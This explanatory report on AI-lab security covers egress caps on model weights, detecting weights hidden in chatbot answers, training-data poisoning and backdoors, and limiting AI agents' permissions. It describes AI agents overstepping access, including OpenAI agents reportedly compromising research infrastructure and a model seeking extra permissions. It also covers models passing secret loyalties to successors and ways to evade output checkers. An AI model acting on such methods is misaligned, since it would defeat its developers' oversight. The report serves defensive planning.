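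To allow for compressed and partial copies, RAND advises companies to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. If the 1-terabyte model counts as 100 gigabytes, the 5.6 days in the table become 13 hours. This allowance roughly cancels the gain from the compression, although it may be too pessimistic for a model already stored in compressed form.

### Compressing what the model writes

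Text compresses well because much of it is predictable. A small language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, based on the text so far. Arithmetic coding then uses fewer bits for more likely tokens, about one bit for a token with a probability of one half and about ten for a token with a probability of one in 1,000. Outside the protected data center, a second copy of the small model makes the same predictions and turns the bits back into text. The company can use a small model that anyone may download, so it loses nothing if somebody steals that copy.

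Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this on a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Gzip, a standard compression program, reduced the text to 0.77 of its size by their measure. Arithmetic coding with Mistral-7B, a small open model, reduced it to 0.18. They then grouped the conversations by topic and trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model, for each of ten topics. With the adapter for the right topic, the ratio fell to 0.09 on average. It was 0.13 with an adapter for the wrong topic, and 0.10 when a program chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone.

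The ratio depends on what customers ask for. With the right adapter, it fell to 0.05 for role-play, but only to 0.11 for general chat and creative writing. It fell similarly in a second collection of conversations, from 0.17 to 0.10.

A model can also rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition math problems, this lowered the compression ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, which would lengthen the theft in Rinberg's example from 14 days to 26. But the customer then receives the shortened answer instead of the original. The paper measured whether the short answers were still correct, but not whether they were as clear or complete.

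The most extreme method in the paper is based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten one-bit answers have to leave the data center, compared with about 18,000 bits for a typical full answer to a competition math problem. The questions don't need to be sent, because the protected side can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same ones.

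Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of problems, using models from the Claude 4.5 family. After asking Opus ten questions, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed and Opus could solve on the easier sets, and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. The researchers also had Haiku answer its own questions, to see how much of the improvement came from Opus.

| Problem set | Problems | Solved with Opus answering | Solved with Haiku answering itself |
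|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition math (AIME) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

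The 72% comes from only 12 problems. More importantly, Haiku did nearly as well on its own in most rows, and slightly better in two, so most of the gain seems to come from giving the small model more time to think. In 31% of the successful cases, Opus answered "yes" to every question. Opus also had the correct answer in front of it, which it would not have with a real customer. Raising the number of questions to 100 helped only a little, and inconsistently.

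Rinberg calculates that the method would extend the one-day theft to 250 days if it worked every time. It sometimes fails, and Rinberg writes that it is not ready for production. When it fails, the customer gets a wrong answer to a question Opus would have answered correctly, perhaps with no sign of the error. Nobody has tested the method on open-ended work such as writing or advice.

Even ordinary arithmetic coding works only if both copies of the small model make exactly the same predictions. Different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, and one mismatch can garble everything after it. The paper suggests restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but says this needs more work. For now, the ten should probably use a compression ratio of 1 in their calculations.

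### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A cap limits how much data leaves, regardless of what the data contains. A thief who controls the servers that answer customers could therefore hide the weights inside normal-looking answers. Wherever two next words are about equally likely, the thief's software uses one word to send a 0 or the other to send a 1. The text still reads well, and an accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and recovers the bits.

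*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to catch this. A language model chooses among likely tokens using random numbers, which the software generates from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, it should choose almost the same tokens every time. The company records the prompt, answer and seed of every request, and a separate trusted server re-runs a secret random sample. The server already has the finished answer, so it can check all the tokens in one pass, which takes much less computing than generating them.

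The match is never perfect, again because of rounding. In the paper's experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently without any tampering, and a careful thief can hide data only in those tokens. The checker scores each token by how likely it was under the recorded seed. If the score is low, the checker also looks at how highly the model ranked that token before any randomness was applied. A low-scoring token counts as "suspicious" if it was among the model's top choices and "dangerous" if it was not.

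Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models on 500 real user prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an undetected thief could hide data in less than 0.5% of the outgoing text, while the checker wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of legitimate tokens. This would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a 1-terabyte model from a data center with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take over 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% is an upper limit, calculated from the choices the checker would accept, so a real thief would probably manage less.

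The company would need to re-run only a small share of its answers. At 1 terabyte of text a day and 2 kilobytes per answer, it sends out 500 million answers a day. If 1% of them carried hidden data, re-running one answer in 5,000 would catch about 1,000 of those each day.

A small team should read the method's assumptions closely. The trusted server must be out of the thief's reach, nobody may alter the records, the thief must not be able to predict which answers the server will check, and the text must be the only way for data to leave. According to the paper, the method can't stand alone, and it detects hidden data but doesn't block it.

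The 2025 paper also leaves open how to decide from the scores of millions of tokens when to raise the alarm. Checking one answer in 5,000 still means checking about 100 million tokens a day, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 10,000 false flags a day. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which is to raise the alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off in at least 98% of simulated honest streams of 250 answers, and it never caught an attacker who didn't know the seed.

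Their own method keeps a running total of evidence, which rises when mismatches are more common than in honest traffic. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is below 1%, provided the traffic still resembles the honest sample they used to set it up. In simulations, it caught the attacker who didn't know the seed in every stream, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

An attacker who knows the seed can choose to hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied, which makes the attacker much harder to catch. On one model, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught this attacker after a median of 85 answers, at a rate of 0.026 bits per token. On another, they had not caught it after 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that higher rate, a service that produces a terabyte of text a day could leak about 1.9 gigabytes of stolen data daily. Stealing a 1-terabyte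 model would then take more than 500 days, and stealing a 100-megabyte adapter would take a little over an hour.

The checker slows down a thief who wants to stay hidden, while the cap slows down one who is willing to set off every alarm as long as the copy finishes first. Because they slow down different thieves, their effects don't multiply. If a company's cap makes copying the weights take ten days and its checker slows theft 200-fold, the company does not have 2,000 days before a copy finishes.

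### What the extra days are for

A cap never stops a theft by itself. If nobody responds, the thief simply finishes later.

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts that take months or years. The slowest thefts may not be worth completing, since newer models could make the stolen one uninteresting before the theft is finished. In a reply under the 2026 post, Rinberg says the cap is meant to turn the fastest kind of theft into one that takes days or weeks. Monitoring and the people who respond to it then have to detect and stop the theft.

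A thief who used the whole cap would leave no room for customers, so the shortest times in the table describe a theft that would be very easy to notice. One commenter raised this by asking whether someone wouldn't notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A more careful thief would use only the spare room above normal traffic. With a ratio of 0.09 and a margin of two, the spare room in Rinberg's example is 90 gigabytes a day, and the theft takes 11 days instead of 5.6. Outgoing traffic would still double, which is easy to see if somebody is watching. A tighter margin leaves the careful thief less room, but it also makes it more likely that a busy day will delay real customers.

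Rinberg agreed with the commenter and replied that the times are easy to scale. If a thief can use only a tenth of the traffic, the theft takes ten times as long. The cap is meant for cases where the monitoring fails or the thief has switched it off.

If a cap makes copying the whole model take 5.6 days and nobody reads the alert over a weekend, the thief already has almost half the model and needs only about three more days. The thief keeps that half even if the company then cuts the connection, and needs only the rest after getting in again next month. The company therefore has to find out how the thief got in before it reconnects anything.

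Somebody therefore needs permission to disconnect the system without first finding an executive. The ten can ask the cluster team to name two or three people who may cut a research cluster's outgoing connection at any hour, and to practice it once. This agreement should be much easier to get for a research cluster than for the public service, where an unnecessary disconnection would cost the company money within minutes.

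### Research clusters and the experts' dispute

RAND reports a "heated debate" among the experts it consulted about limiting the output of systems that can access weights. Some said this was incredibly useful for preventing theft and need not interfere with legitimate use. Others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Both could be right about different systems. A public service has to send out everything its customers ask for, which may add up to about the size of the model each day. A research cluster mainly takes data in. Researchers send it code and datasets, and take away charts, logs and test scores.

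Suppose the invented company's research cluster normally sends out 10 gigabytes a day, its public service sends out 1 terabyte, and each has an uncompressed cap of twice its normal traffic.

| What the thief takes | Research cluster, 20 gigabytes a day | Public service, 2 terabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Full model (2 terabytes) | 100 days | 1 day |
| Compressed model (500 gigabytes) | 25 days | 6 hours |
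| A quarter of the compressed model (125 gigabytes) | 6 days | 90 minutes |

The optimists seem right about the research cluster, because the cap would rarely bother anyone and gives the company at least several days to respond. The cap is still about 2,000 times looser than RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for a research server. The skeptics have the better argument about the public service, at least until compression is reliable. RAND's experts gave their opinions before the recent work on compression and output checking, which might have changed some of their minds.

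The skeptics are also right that a cap protects only large files. Rinberg estimates that a 100-megabyte adapter would leave in 2.4 hours under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day. A cap does not protect algorithmic insights, which RAND notes can leak through a visible screen. RAND also warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need protection.

Research clusters also have some large legitimate transfers. A researcher may want to download a month of model output to analyze on a laptop. The simplest solution is to put the analysis tools on machines inside the capped area, so that only the finished charts leave. When the company releases a new model, someone has to move 2 terabytes from the cluster to the public servers, which would take 100 days under the cap. That transfer needs its own route, with two-person approval and a fixed list of destinations.

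### Measuring, alerting and capping one cluster

The ten can start by asking the network team to measure outgoing data from the research cluster for 30 days. This should take an engineer a week or two of work and not require anyone to work differently. The team should measure at the network gateway, a separate machine that all outgoing data passes through, because someone who controls the cluster's own computers could falsify their figures. The team needs to record only the amount of data, the time and the destination, not the contents.

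The measurements should cover every way out of the cluster, including backups, administrators' remote connections and links to other clusters. If only the internet connection is capped, a thief could copy the weights to the network that runs the public service and send them out from there.

With a month of figures, the network team can set up alerts. RAND's SL3 list includes automatic detection of large increases in data flow, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that no person could read. An alert for any day above 20 gigabytes would catch a thief in a hurry. A thief who took 5 gigabytes a day would stay below that level and have a quarter of the compressed model in 25 days. A second alert, on the 30-day total, would catch the slower theft because the total would rise from 300 gigabytes to as much as 450.

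The last step is the cap, which the network team can run in report-only mode for the first two weeks. A common design, the token bucket, allows occasional large transfers while limiting the long-run average. The cluster's allowance refills at 20 gigabytes a day and never exceeds 20 gigabytes. A researcher can send 15 gigabytes in one go, but the cluster can't send more than 40 gigabytes in a day or sustain more than 20 gigabytes a day. When the allowance runs out, transfers should wait instead of failing, so that a slow upload doesn't crash somebody's experiment.

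If the cap causes trouble, the network team can raise it within minutes. Raising it should require a second person's approval and leave a record, because a thief would also want to raise it. The team shouldn't raise the cap every time somebody complains. If one project regularly needs more, it is usually better to find out what it is sending.

The network and cluster teams have the authority to do all this. Checking answers for hidden data needs more people, because the team that runs the public service must record seeds and somebody must maintain the trusted server. The ten may get that team to listen by pointing out that the same check finds software bugs, which Rinberg and colleagues count as one of its main benefits. A middle manager could probably approve a trial on a small sample of answers.

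A cap on the public service needs an executive's approval because it could delay paying customers. So does any compression that changes the text they receive. A hardware cap, which RAND first requires at SL4, also needs approval because installing it takes money, downtime and often the compute provider's consent. An attacker who takes over the gateway can switch off a software cap but cannot exceed the speed of the hardware. The ten can tell the executive that Anthropic already uses egress limits, and show how many hours it would take to copy the company's own model at the speed its public service can send data today.

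## Protecting training runs from tampering by people and AI agents

An egress limit doesn't protect against someone who tampers with a model instead of copying it, and the company may then release the altered model itself. Security engineers call protection against theft "confidentiality" and protection against unauthorized changes "integrity". Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that RAND's work gives developers a framework for confidentiality, but nobody has published an equivalent for integrity. The ten concerned employees therefore have no list of security levels to work from, but several useful measures are ordinary engineering practice.

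### What tampering can do to a model

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in test scores, but subversion can be much harder to find. Evaluators can detect a political slant by asking a model many political questions, but a backdoor has no effect until a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the model's input. A model with a secret loyalty would serve somebody's interests all the time, without a trigger.

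At least one backdoor seems to have been created by accident. Banerjee, in an essay on the same subject, writes that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator posted so many prompts on X for defeating safety rules that Grok 4, which was trained on X posts, dropped its safeguards when a user typed the researcher's name. Secret loyalties have so far appeared mostly in experiments. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train simple ones into open-weight models, and audits that only question the model from outside miss them.

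Outsiders can plant text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. They cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the effect they want. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, uses mostly private data, so poisoning it usually requires inside access. An insider may also be able to read the code that filters the data. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check post-training data less strictly than internet data, because they worry more about outsiders.

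Filtering alone is unlikely to stop attackers from poisoning training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents, or about 287,000 tokens at 1,150 tokens each, were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, this would still be only 0.0003% of the data. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model several hundred times larger than any in the study, which nobody has shown. But even if the true number were 100 times higher, the attacker would need to plant only about 0.03% of the data.

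### Fine-tuning runs that nobody reviews

An insider can also train the company's model further on the company's own chips. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025), who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, argues that model security should prevent any employee from carrying out a large fine-tuning run without monitoring, as well as prevent anyone from stealing the weights.

Theft and tampering should be considered together because someone who can fine-tune a model on the company's servers gets much of what a thief wants. They could remove the model's safeguards and use it there, and the answers they took out would be far too small to reach a limit on outbound data. They could also train in a hidden behavior and share the result with colleagues as an ordinary research model.

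These runs are "large" only compared with everyday experiments. A 2-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight has a trillion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes 600 billion billion operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 64 chips could finish in six and a half hours. A 90-day training run on 20,000 such chips would use about 100,000 times as much computing.

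An alert for unusually big jobs would therefore miss most fine-tuning. The cluster team will do better with a rule that counts any job that loads protected weights for training as large, however few chips it uses. That rule also covers jobs that save only a small adapter, which would not trigger the earlier alert for new folders above 100 gigabytes.

### Five inexpensive controls

The costs here are rough guesses for the same invented company of about 1,000 employees.

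| Control | Owner | Likely cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer for changes to training code | Training team | Days to set up, then 7 hours a week | Edits by one person acting alone | Harmful changes that look reasonable |
| Fingerprints of checkpoints | Storage team and public-service team | 1–2 engineer-weeks | Files that someone altered or swapped after saving | Tampering before the file was saved |
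| Record of where data came from | Data team | 3–6 engineer-weeks for post-training data | Data that nobody can account for | Poison from an approved source |
| Owner and purpose for each large job | Cluster team | 1 engineer-week, then a minute per job | Runs outside any known project | A false but plausible purpose |
| Alerts on large jobs without an owner | Cluster team | Days, then under an hour a week | Forgotten scripts and misused accounts | Jobs with false details |

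**Reviewing code.** Most engineering teams already review changes to their main programs, but they are more likely to miss changes to settings files, lists of datasets, filtering code and scripts that people run from their own folders. A single new line in a dataset list can add millions of documents to a run, so it deserves the same review as a change to the program. If the training team finds 40 such unreviewed changes a week and each takes ten minutes to check, the work adds up to just under seven hours a week.

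Training runs crash at night, and nobody will accept a rule that leaves thousands of chips idle until morning. The on-call engineer can make the repair alone if the system records it and someone else reviews it the next day. If the reviewer finds a problem, the team can go back to the last checkpoint before the repair. The team would lose some training time, but much less than if it found the problem after release.

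Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to approve changes to datasets and filters as well. They also suggest dividing the filters among separate teams, so that no insider understands the whole process. The ten should probably not adopt that proposal because, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, it slows the work down, may lead to worse filters and gives more power to the few people who do know the whole process. An easier measure they suggest is to add a few samples that the filters should reject and check that they do. If the samples get through, somebody has either broken the filter by accident or tampered with it.

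**Hashing checkpoints.** A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one weight in a checkpoint produces a different hash. The storage system can calculate a hash when it saves a checkpoint and again when a job loads it. If the two differ, the file has changed in between. The system should store the hashes in the same protected place as the audit log, because anyone who can alter both a checkpoint and its recorded hash can make them match.

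Reading a 2-terabyte checkpoint at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes, so reading all 180 checkpoints from the earlier 90-day run would take 50 hours of machine time. Several machines can share this work without holding up the run. Legitimate changes are more of a nuisance, because compressing a model or converting it to another format also changes its hash. The team has to record the new hash each time and note which checkpoint the file came from. Otherwise the check will raise an alarm at every release, and engineers will soon learn to ignore it.

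The same check protects models in use. Banerjee describes a "model swap", in which someone replaces the approved weights with a version they trained themselves. Precautions with the training data don't help in that case, because the company is serving a different model. The public-service team can prevent most swaps by comparing the weights with the approved hash whenever a server loads them, and periodically afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne would also require several people to authorize each release, and a record of who approved it and which tests the model had passed.

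Hashes do not work during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed file to compare them with. A hash also shows only that a file has not changed since the system recorded the hash. If someone poisoned the training data a month earlier, the finished model will still have a valid hash.

Saving the whole model at every step of a 100,000-step run would produce 200 petabytes of checkpoints, which would cost $4 million a month to store at the earlier price of $20 per terabyte. It is more practical to record the code version, settings, random seed and data batches used between one checkpoint and the next. Investigators could then repeat a suspicious 12-hour stretch and compare the results. Repeating 12 hours of a 90-day run would cost about $430,000 if the full run cost as much as GPT-4 reportedly did. The results would not match exactly, because large training runs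 are not fully reproducible. Banerjee and Aarne list this as a problem for further research.

Crude tampering can be easier to detect. Adding random noise to the weights suddenly raises the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), which developers already record throughout a run. Banerjee "wouldn't be surprised" if they are moving too fast to look. An automatic alert for sudden jumps would take a few days to write. Some jumps will have innocent causes, but the training team will want to know about those too.

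**Recording where data came from.** Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and collection date of text from the internet, and the name of the model that wrote any model-generated data. They also recommend recording every filter and edit applied to the data, along with a hash of each finished dataset. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also lists tracking the origins of data and models among the key measures in its guidance, *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

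The name of the model that wrote the training data matters because of an effect called subliminal learning. In experiments that Banerjee describes, researchers told one model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. The preference transferred only when both models derived from the same base model, so the effect matters most when a developer fine-tunes a model on text that another version of the same model wrote. A reviewer reading the numbers would find nothing wrong, but with a record of which model wrote them, investigators would at least know which datasets to suspect.

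Doing this for trillions of tokens of pre-training data is a big project. The ten could start with post-training data, which is much smaller and more likely to be an insider's target. They can ask the data team to keep each approved dataset in storage that blocks edits, so that any correction creates a new version that records who made it. Researchers will find this slightly irritating when they fix a typo, but they may appreciate it when they need to know which version of a dataset produced an earlier result.

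**Giving every large job an owner.** The job scheduler can prompt users for an owner's name and a project when they submit a large job. This takes less than a minute, and the scheduler can save the answers for repeated runs. The owner should still work on the project, which a program can check against the staff directory once a day.

If the cluster runs 20 large jobs a day and 2% lack a valid owner, the cluster team will get about three alerts a week. Nearly all will come from forgotten scripts or jobs whose owner has moved to another team. The team should ask before stopping a job, because killing a legitimate run could waste days of work. Meanwhile, it can block the resulting model from being released or shared internally until an owner comes forward.

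An insider can charge a run to a plausible project, but the project's manager might notice the unfamiliar run in a weekly list of jobs charged to it. The list takes almost no effort to send, and managers may read it because it also shows what their teams are spending.

### What to do first

If the ten have time for only one of these controls, they should probably check the hashes of models in use, to make sure that people are using the model the company tested. Swapping a model requires no skill at poisoning data, and the replacement may never have gone through the company's tests. The record of post-training data should come next, because it gives testers something to search if they suspect a backdoor. Banerjee suggests running all the training data through the finished model and looking for bad behavior, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of computing,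 and it works only if nobody could have removed the poisoned data from the record.

Nobody has tested that order of priority. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls for experiments that measure how well existing defenses work against this threat, which suggests there is little evidence. It is not known whether auditors with a complete data record would reliably find a backdoor planted by someone who understood their methods. Banerjee and Aarne also report published poisoning methods that filters miss even when the defenders know how the attack works. The controls in the table have an advantage here because they do not depend on recognizing poison. They make it harder for one person to add something without a record of who did it.

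The same agenda recommends strict limits on access to training systems "including for executives". Banerjee and Aarne explain that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the review of their own conduct. The ten can't police their executives, but an executive rarely needs to edit a dataset personally, so the data team can leave executives off the list of editors, as it does everyone else who doesn't need the permission. That rule is much easier to agree on before an executive asks for an exception.

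### AI agents with an employee's permissions

Developers use AI agents to write training code, prepare data and run experiments. The simplest way to set up an agent is to let it use an employee's account. The agent can then do anything the account allows, including actions unrelated to its task, and the log records everything it does under the employee's name.

AI agents can change training code much faster than people can. An engineer might submit ten changes in a day. If the engineer's account runs 20 agents that each submit a change every half hour, it submits 960. Nobody can review that many properly, and an error or a malicious instruction can spread through dozens of files before anyone reads the first of them. The company can limit agents to the number of changes its reviewers can check. The employee who gave an agent its task should not count as the second reviewer, since one person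 and a program could then approve anything.

Both people who misuse agents and the agents themselves pose a danger. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a model with goals its developers did not intend might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a similar scenario from Davidson's 2026 research agenda, in which secretly loyal models do most of a company's AI research and make sure that later models share the loyalty. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models probably could not carry out such an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Tampering with a successor would take more than that, but a company can no longer assume that its agents will stay out of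 the systems where such tampering would happen.

The basic remedies for agents are the same as for people, with stricter settings. The team that manages accounts can give **each agent its own identity**, linked to its task and the employee who started it. If something goes wrong, the team can then cut off one agent without locking out the employee or stopping the employee's other agents.

Each agent should have **only the permissions its task requires**. An agent that fixes bugs in the data-loading code needs to read that code and propose changes, but not to approve the changes, edit the datasets or submit large jobs. The account team can start with a few standard sets of permissions for common tasks, because engineers given a list of 200 permissions tend to select all of them.

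Agents should have **no access to the weights or to evaluation settings**. Very few tasks require an agent to open a weight file, and when an experiment needs the model, the agent can request a standard job that a person has approved. Evaluation settings determine how the company tests a model and what counts as passing. If an agent can change them, the company can't trust the results, even if the agent only meant to fix a test that kept failing.

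**Credentials should expire** when the task ends, or after a fixed period such as eight hours. A password that an agent leaves in a log file will then be useless by the next day. Long training runs are an exception, but they should already have their own accounts, so an agent's credentials can expire without interrupting them.

In May 2026 the national cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) recommended much of this in guidance on AI agents, CyberScoop reported. They advise giving each agent a verified identity and short-lived credentials, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The ten may find the guidance useful when they talk to the account team, because it comes from governments rather than from colleagues known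 as worriers.

At the invented company, setting up separate identities might take three to six engineer-weeks. Engineers will mainly complain that agents stop halfway through a task because they lack a permission. Some will give the agent their own password, as employees lend accounts to colleagues who are waiting for access. The account team can reduce this by running the limits in report-only mode for the first two weeks and answering requests for more access within minutes. If the limits still cause trouble, the team can widen one agent's permissions without changing anyone else's.

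### What personnel security offers

Employers and governments have long experience with trusted people who do harm. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) ask how much of that experience applies to AI. Martin formerly ran the British government's authority on protective security, and Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

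Most official programs have not made that change. Pistillo and colleagues found that the US government's rules on insider risk mostly refer to a person or personnel, so they may not cover AI models that have the same access. They recommend testing a model in the setting where it will work, and deciding in advance which behavior would disqualify it and how to withdraw its access. A small company can write these decisions on one page. For example, if an agent tries to open a decoy file, the account team suspends it and two people review what it was doing.

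Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into measures taken before an organization trusts someone, measures taken afterwards, and foundations such as leadership and clear responsibility. The measures taken afterwards carry over best to AI, where access controls, limits on outgoing data, ways to report concerns, and investigations all have fairly direct equivalents.

Martin and Mercer's warning about access that grows over time also applies to AI agents. Employees often keep old permissions when they change jobs, as 40 people at the invented company had done. An agent could accumulate permissions too, and Martin and Mercer suggest it might even persuade an administrator to grant more by saying it could not finish its work without them. They also point out that companies may examine an upgraded model less carefully than the original. When a new model takes over an existing agent's identity,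 the account team should treat it as a new employee and not let it inherit all of its predecessor's permissions.

The comparison with employees is weaker before the organization grants access. Employers check a job applicant's identity, work history, criminal record and debts, and none of these checks applies directly to a model. Martin and Mercer propose looking at the model's training data, test results and reputation instead. One advantage with AI is that a company can run thousands of tests on a model in a day, which no employee would put up with. But a model may pass every test and still contain a backdoor, so passing them is not equivalent to an employee's 20 years of good conduct.

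Personnel security also looks for signs of motive, such as grievances, money problems and contact with foreign intelligence services, which is difficult to do with a model. A model has no money problems, and Martin and Mercer doubt that its misleading answers show an intention to deceive in the human sense. Whether they do hardly matters to a team protecting training runs, because limited permissions work the same way whether an agent is scheming, confused or following instructions that an outsider hid in a document.

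Threats of punishment probably matter even less for AI agents. An employee who tampers with a training run may lose their job or go to prison, which will deter some people. Martin and Mercer note that nobody knows whether an AI system could meaningfully be held accountable, or who should be accountable in its place. Naming an employee as the owner of each agent settles the practical part of this problem, because that employee then has a reason to check what the agent is doing.

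Two-person approval also works better with people than with copies of a model, because two employees are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they share any backdoor, and having one approve the other's changes adds little protection. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other, which should help, although those models may share much of their training data. For changes to training code, the second reviewer should still be a person.

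Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both humans and AI. Their examples of AI insiders include a small robot that led 12 others out of a Shanghai showroom and a model that traded on inside information in a simulation, but neither is much evidence of how often an agent at an AI company would misuse its access. Pistillo and colleagues add that bad behavior in an adversarial test does not mean a model will behave that way in use. Since nobody can estimate the risk with any precision, the ten should favor measures that are worth having anyway, such as separate identities, which would be useful even if the only problem were careless agents.

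Comparing AI systems with employees may mislead most about what happens after they leave. Companies collect a departing employee's badge and close their accounts because former staff can still use what they know. AI developers train new models partly on text that their old ones wrote, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors this way. Martin and Mercer find it less plausible that an AI system could keep causing harm after an organization removes it, which may be true of a model that a company buys to answer emails. When a developer retires a model, the account team should close its credentials, and the data team should keep a list of every dataset the model helped write.

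## Testing the measures and keeping them in place

Security measures can stop working without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had run its models on contractors' platforms without the filters that block help with biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the disclosure. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These filters guard against misuse rather than theft, but an access log or an egress limit can also fail unnoticed. Sending the models one test question a month that the filters should block would probably have revealed the gap within weeks.

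### Four numbers

The ten concerned employees can track their progress with four numbers, which one person should be able to collect in an afternoon each month. After six months, the figures for the invented company might look like this.

| Measure | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| People with effective access to the weights | 311 | 168 |
| Share of people with direct access whose access expires by itself | 0% (0 of 280) | 85% (117 of 137) |
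| Copies of the weights that nobody can explain | 26 | 3 |
| Longest wait between a test alert and a person's response | 62 hours | 9 hours |

Of the 168 people, 31 can only grant access to themselves or others. The remaining 137 include 20 engineers who look after the public servers and still have standing access.

An unexplained copy is one with no owner or no stated purpose. The number of unexplained copies can rise because a better search finds more of them, so the team should record every change to its search method. It should also save each month's lists along with the totals, so that it doesn't lack a baseline, as the NSA did.

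In January, the team sent a test alert at six on a Friday evening, and nobody opened it until eight on Monday morning, 62 hours later. A response on Monday might still stop a theft from the capped research cluster. But on the public service, a thief could take a useful part of the model in 90 minutes, so even the team's improved response time of nine hours is far too slow. The team should report its response time next to the shortest theft time for each system, or the improvement will look better than it is.

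### A drill with a dummy file

A drill can show whether the measures work together, which the four numbers don't show. A tester tries to copy a file that looks like a model but contains only random values, while the team records who notices and when.

The storage, cluster and network teams have to agree to the drill in writing beforehand, because it involves their systems. So does the head of security, because the drill will set off alarms. The legal department should check the plan too, since the drill tests employees at work. If the cluster is in a rented data center, somebody should read the compute provider's rules on security testing, because the provider might suspend an account that appears to be stealing data.

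The agreement for the drill can fit on one page. It should name the tester, the account, the file, the destination, the start and end times, and a person who can stop the drill at any time. If a system owner refuses, the team leaves that system out or spends an hour talking through an imaginary theft instead. Nobody should try any part of the drill on their own initiative.

A simple drill has five steps:

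1. The storage team creates a 120-gigabyte dummy file beside the real weights, with the same permissions.
2. The tester requests access with a vague reason, to see whether the second person asks about it.
3. The tester reads the file from an account that has never made a bulk read, which should set off that alert.
4. The tester copies the file to an ordinary research folder, which should set off the alert for copies in unapproved places.
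5. The tester sends 15 gigabytes of it to a storage account that the company owns outside the cluster. With the normal 10 gigabytes of traffic, this passes the 20-gigabyte daily alert but leaves researchers room for their own uploads.

If the system pauses the tester's account at the third step, it has worked as intended, and the head of security can lift the pause so the test can continue to the other alerts. Afterwards the storage team deletes every copy and removes the tester's permission.

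Announcing the first drill is kinder, but later drills are more informative if only the people who signed the page know about them. Those who answer alerts should still treat every alert as real until the head of security tells them it is a drill, because they might otherwise mistake a real theft that week for the drill.

A test should start timing when the tester first reads the file, not when the alert arrives. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview. The route had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights. Its response time alone would look excellent, but it leaves out the weeks when the route was open.

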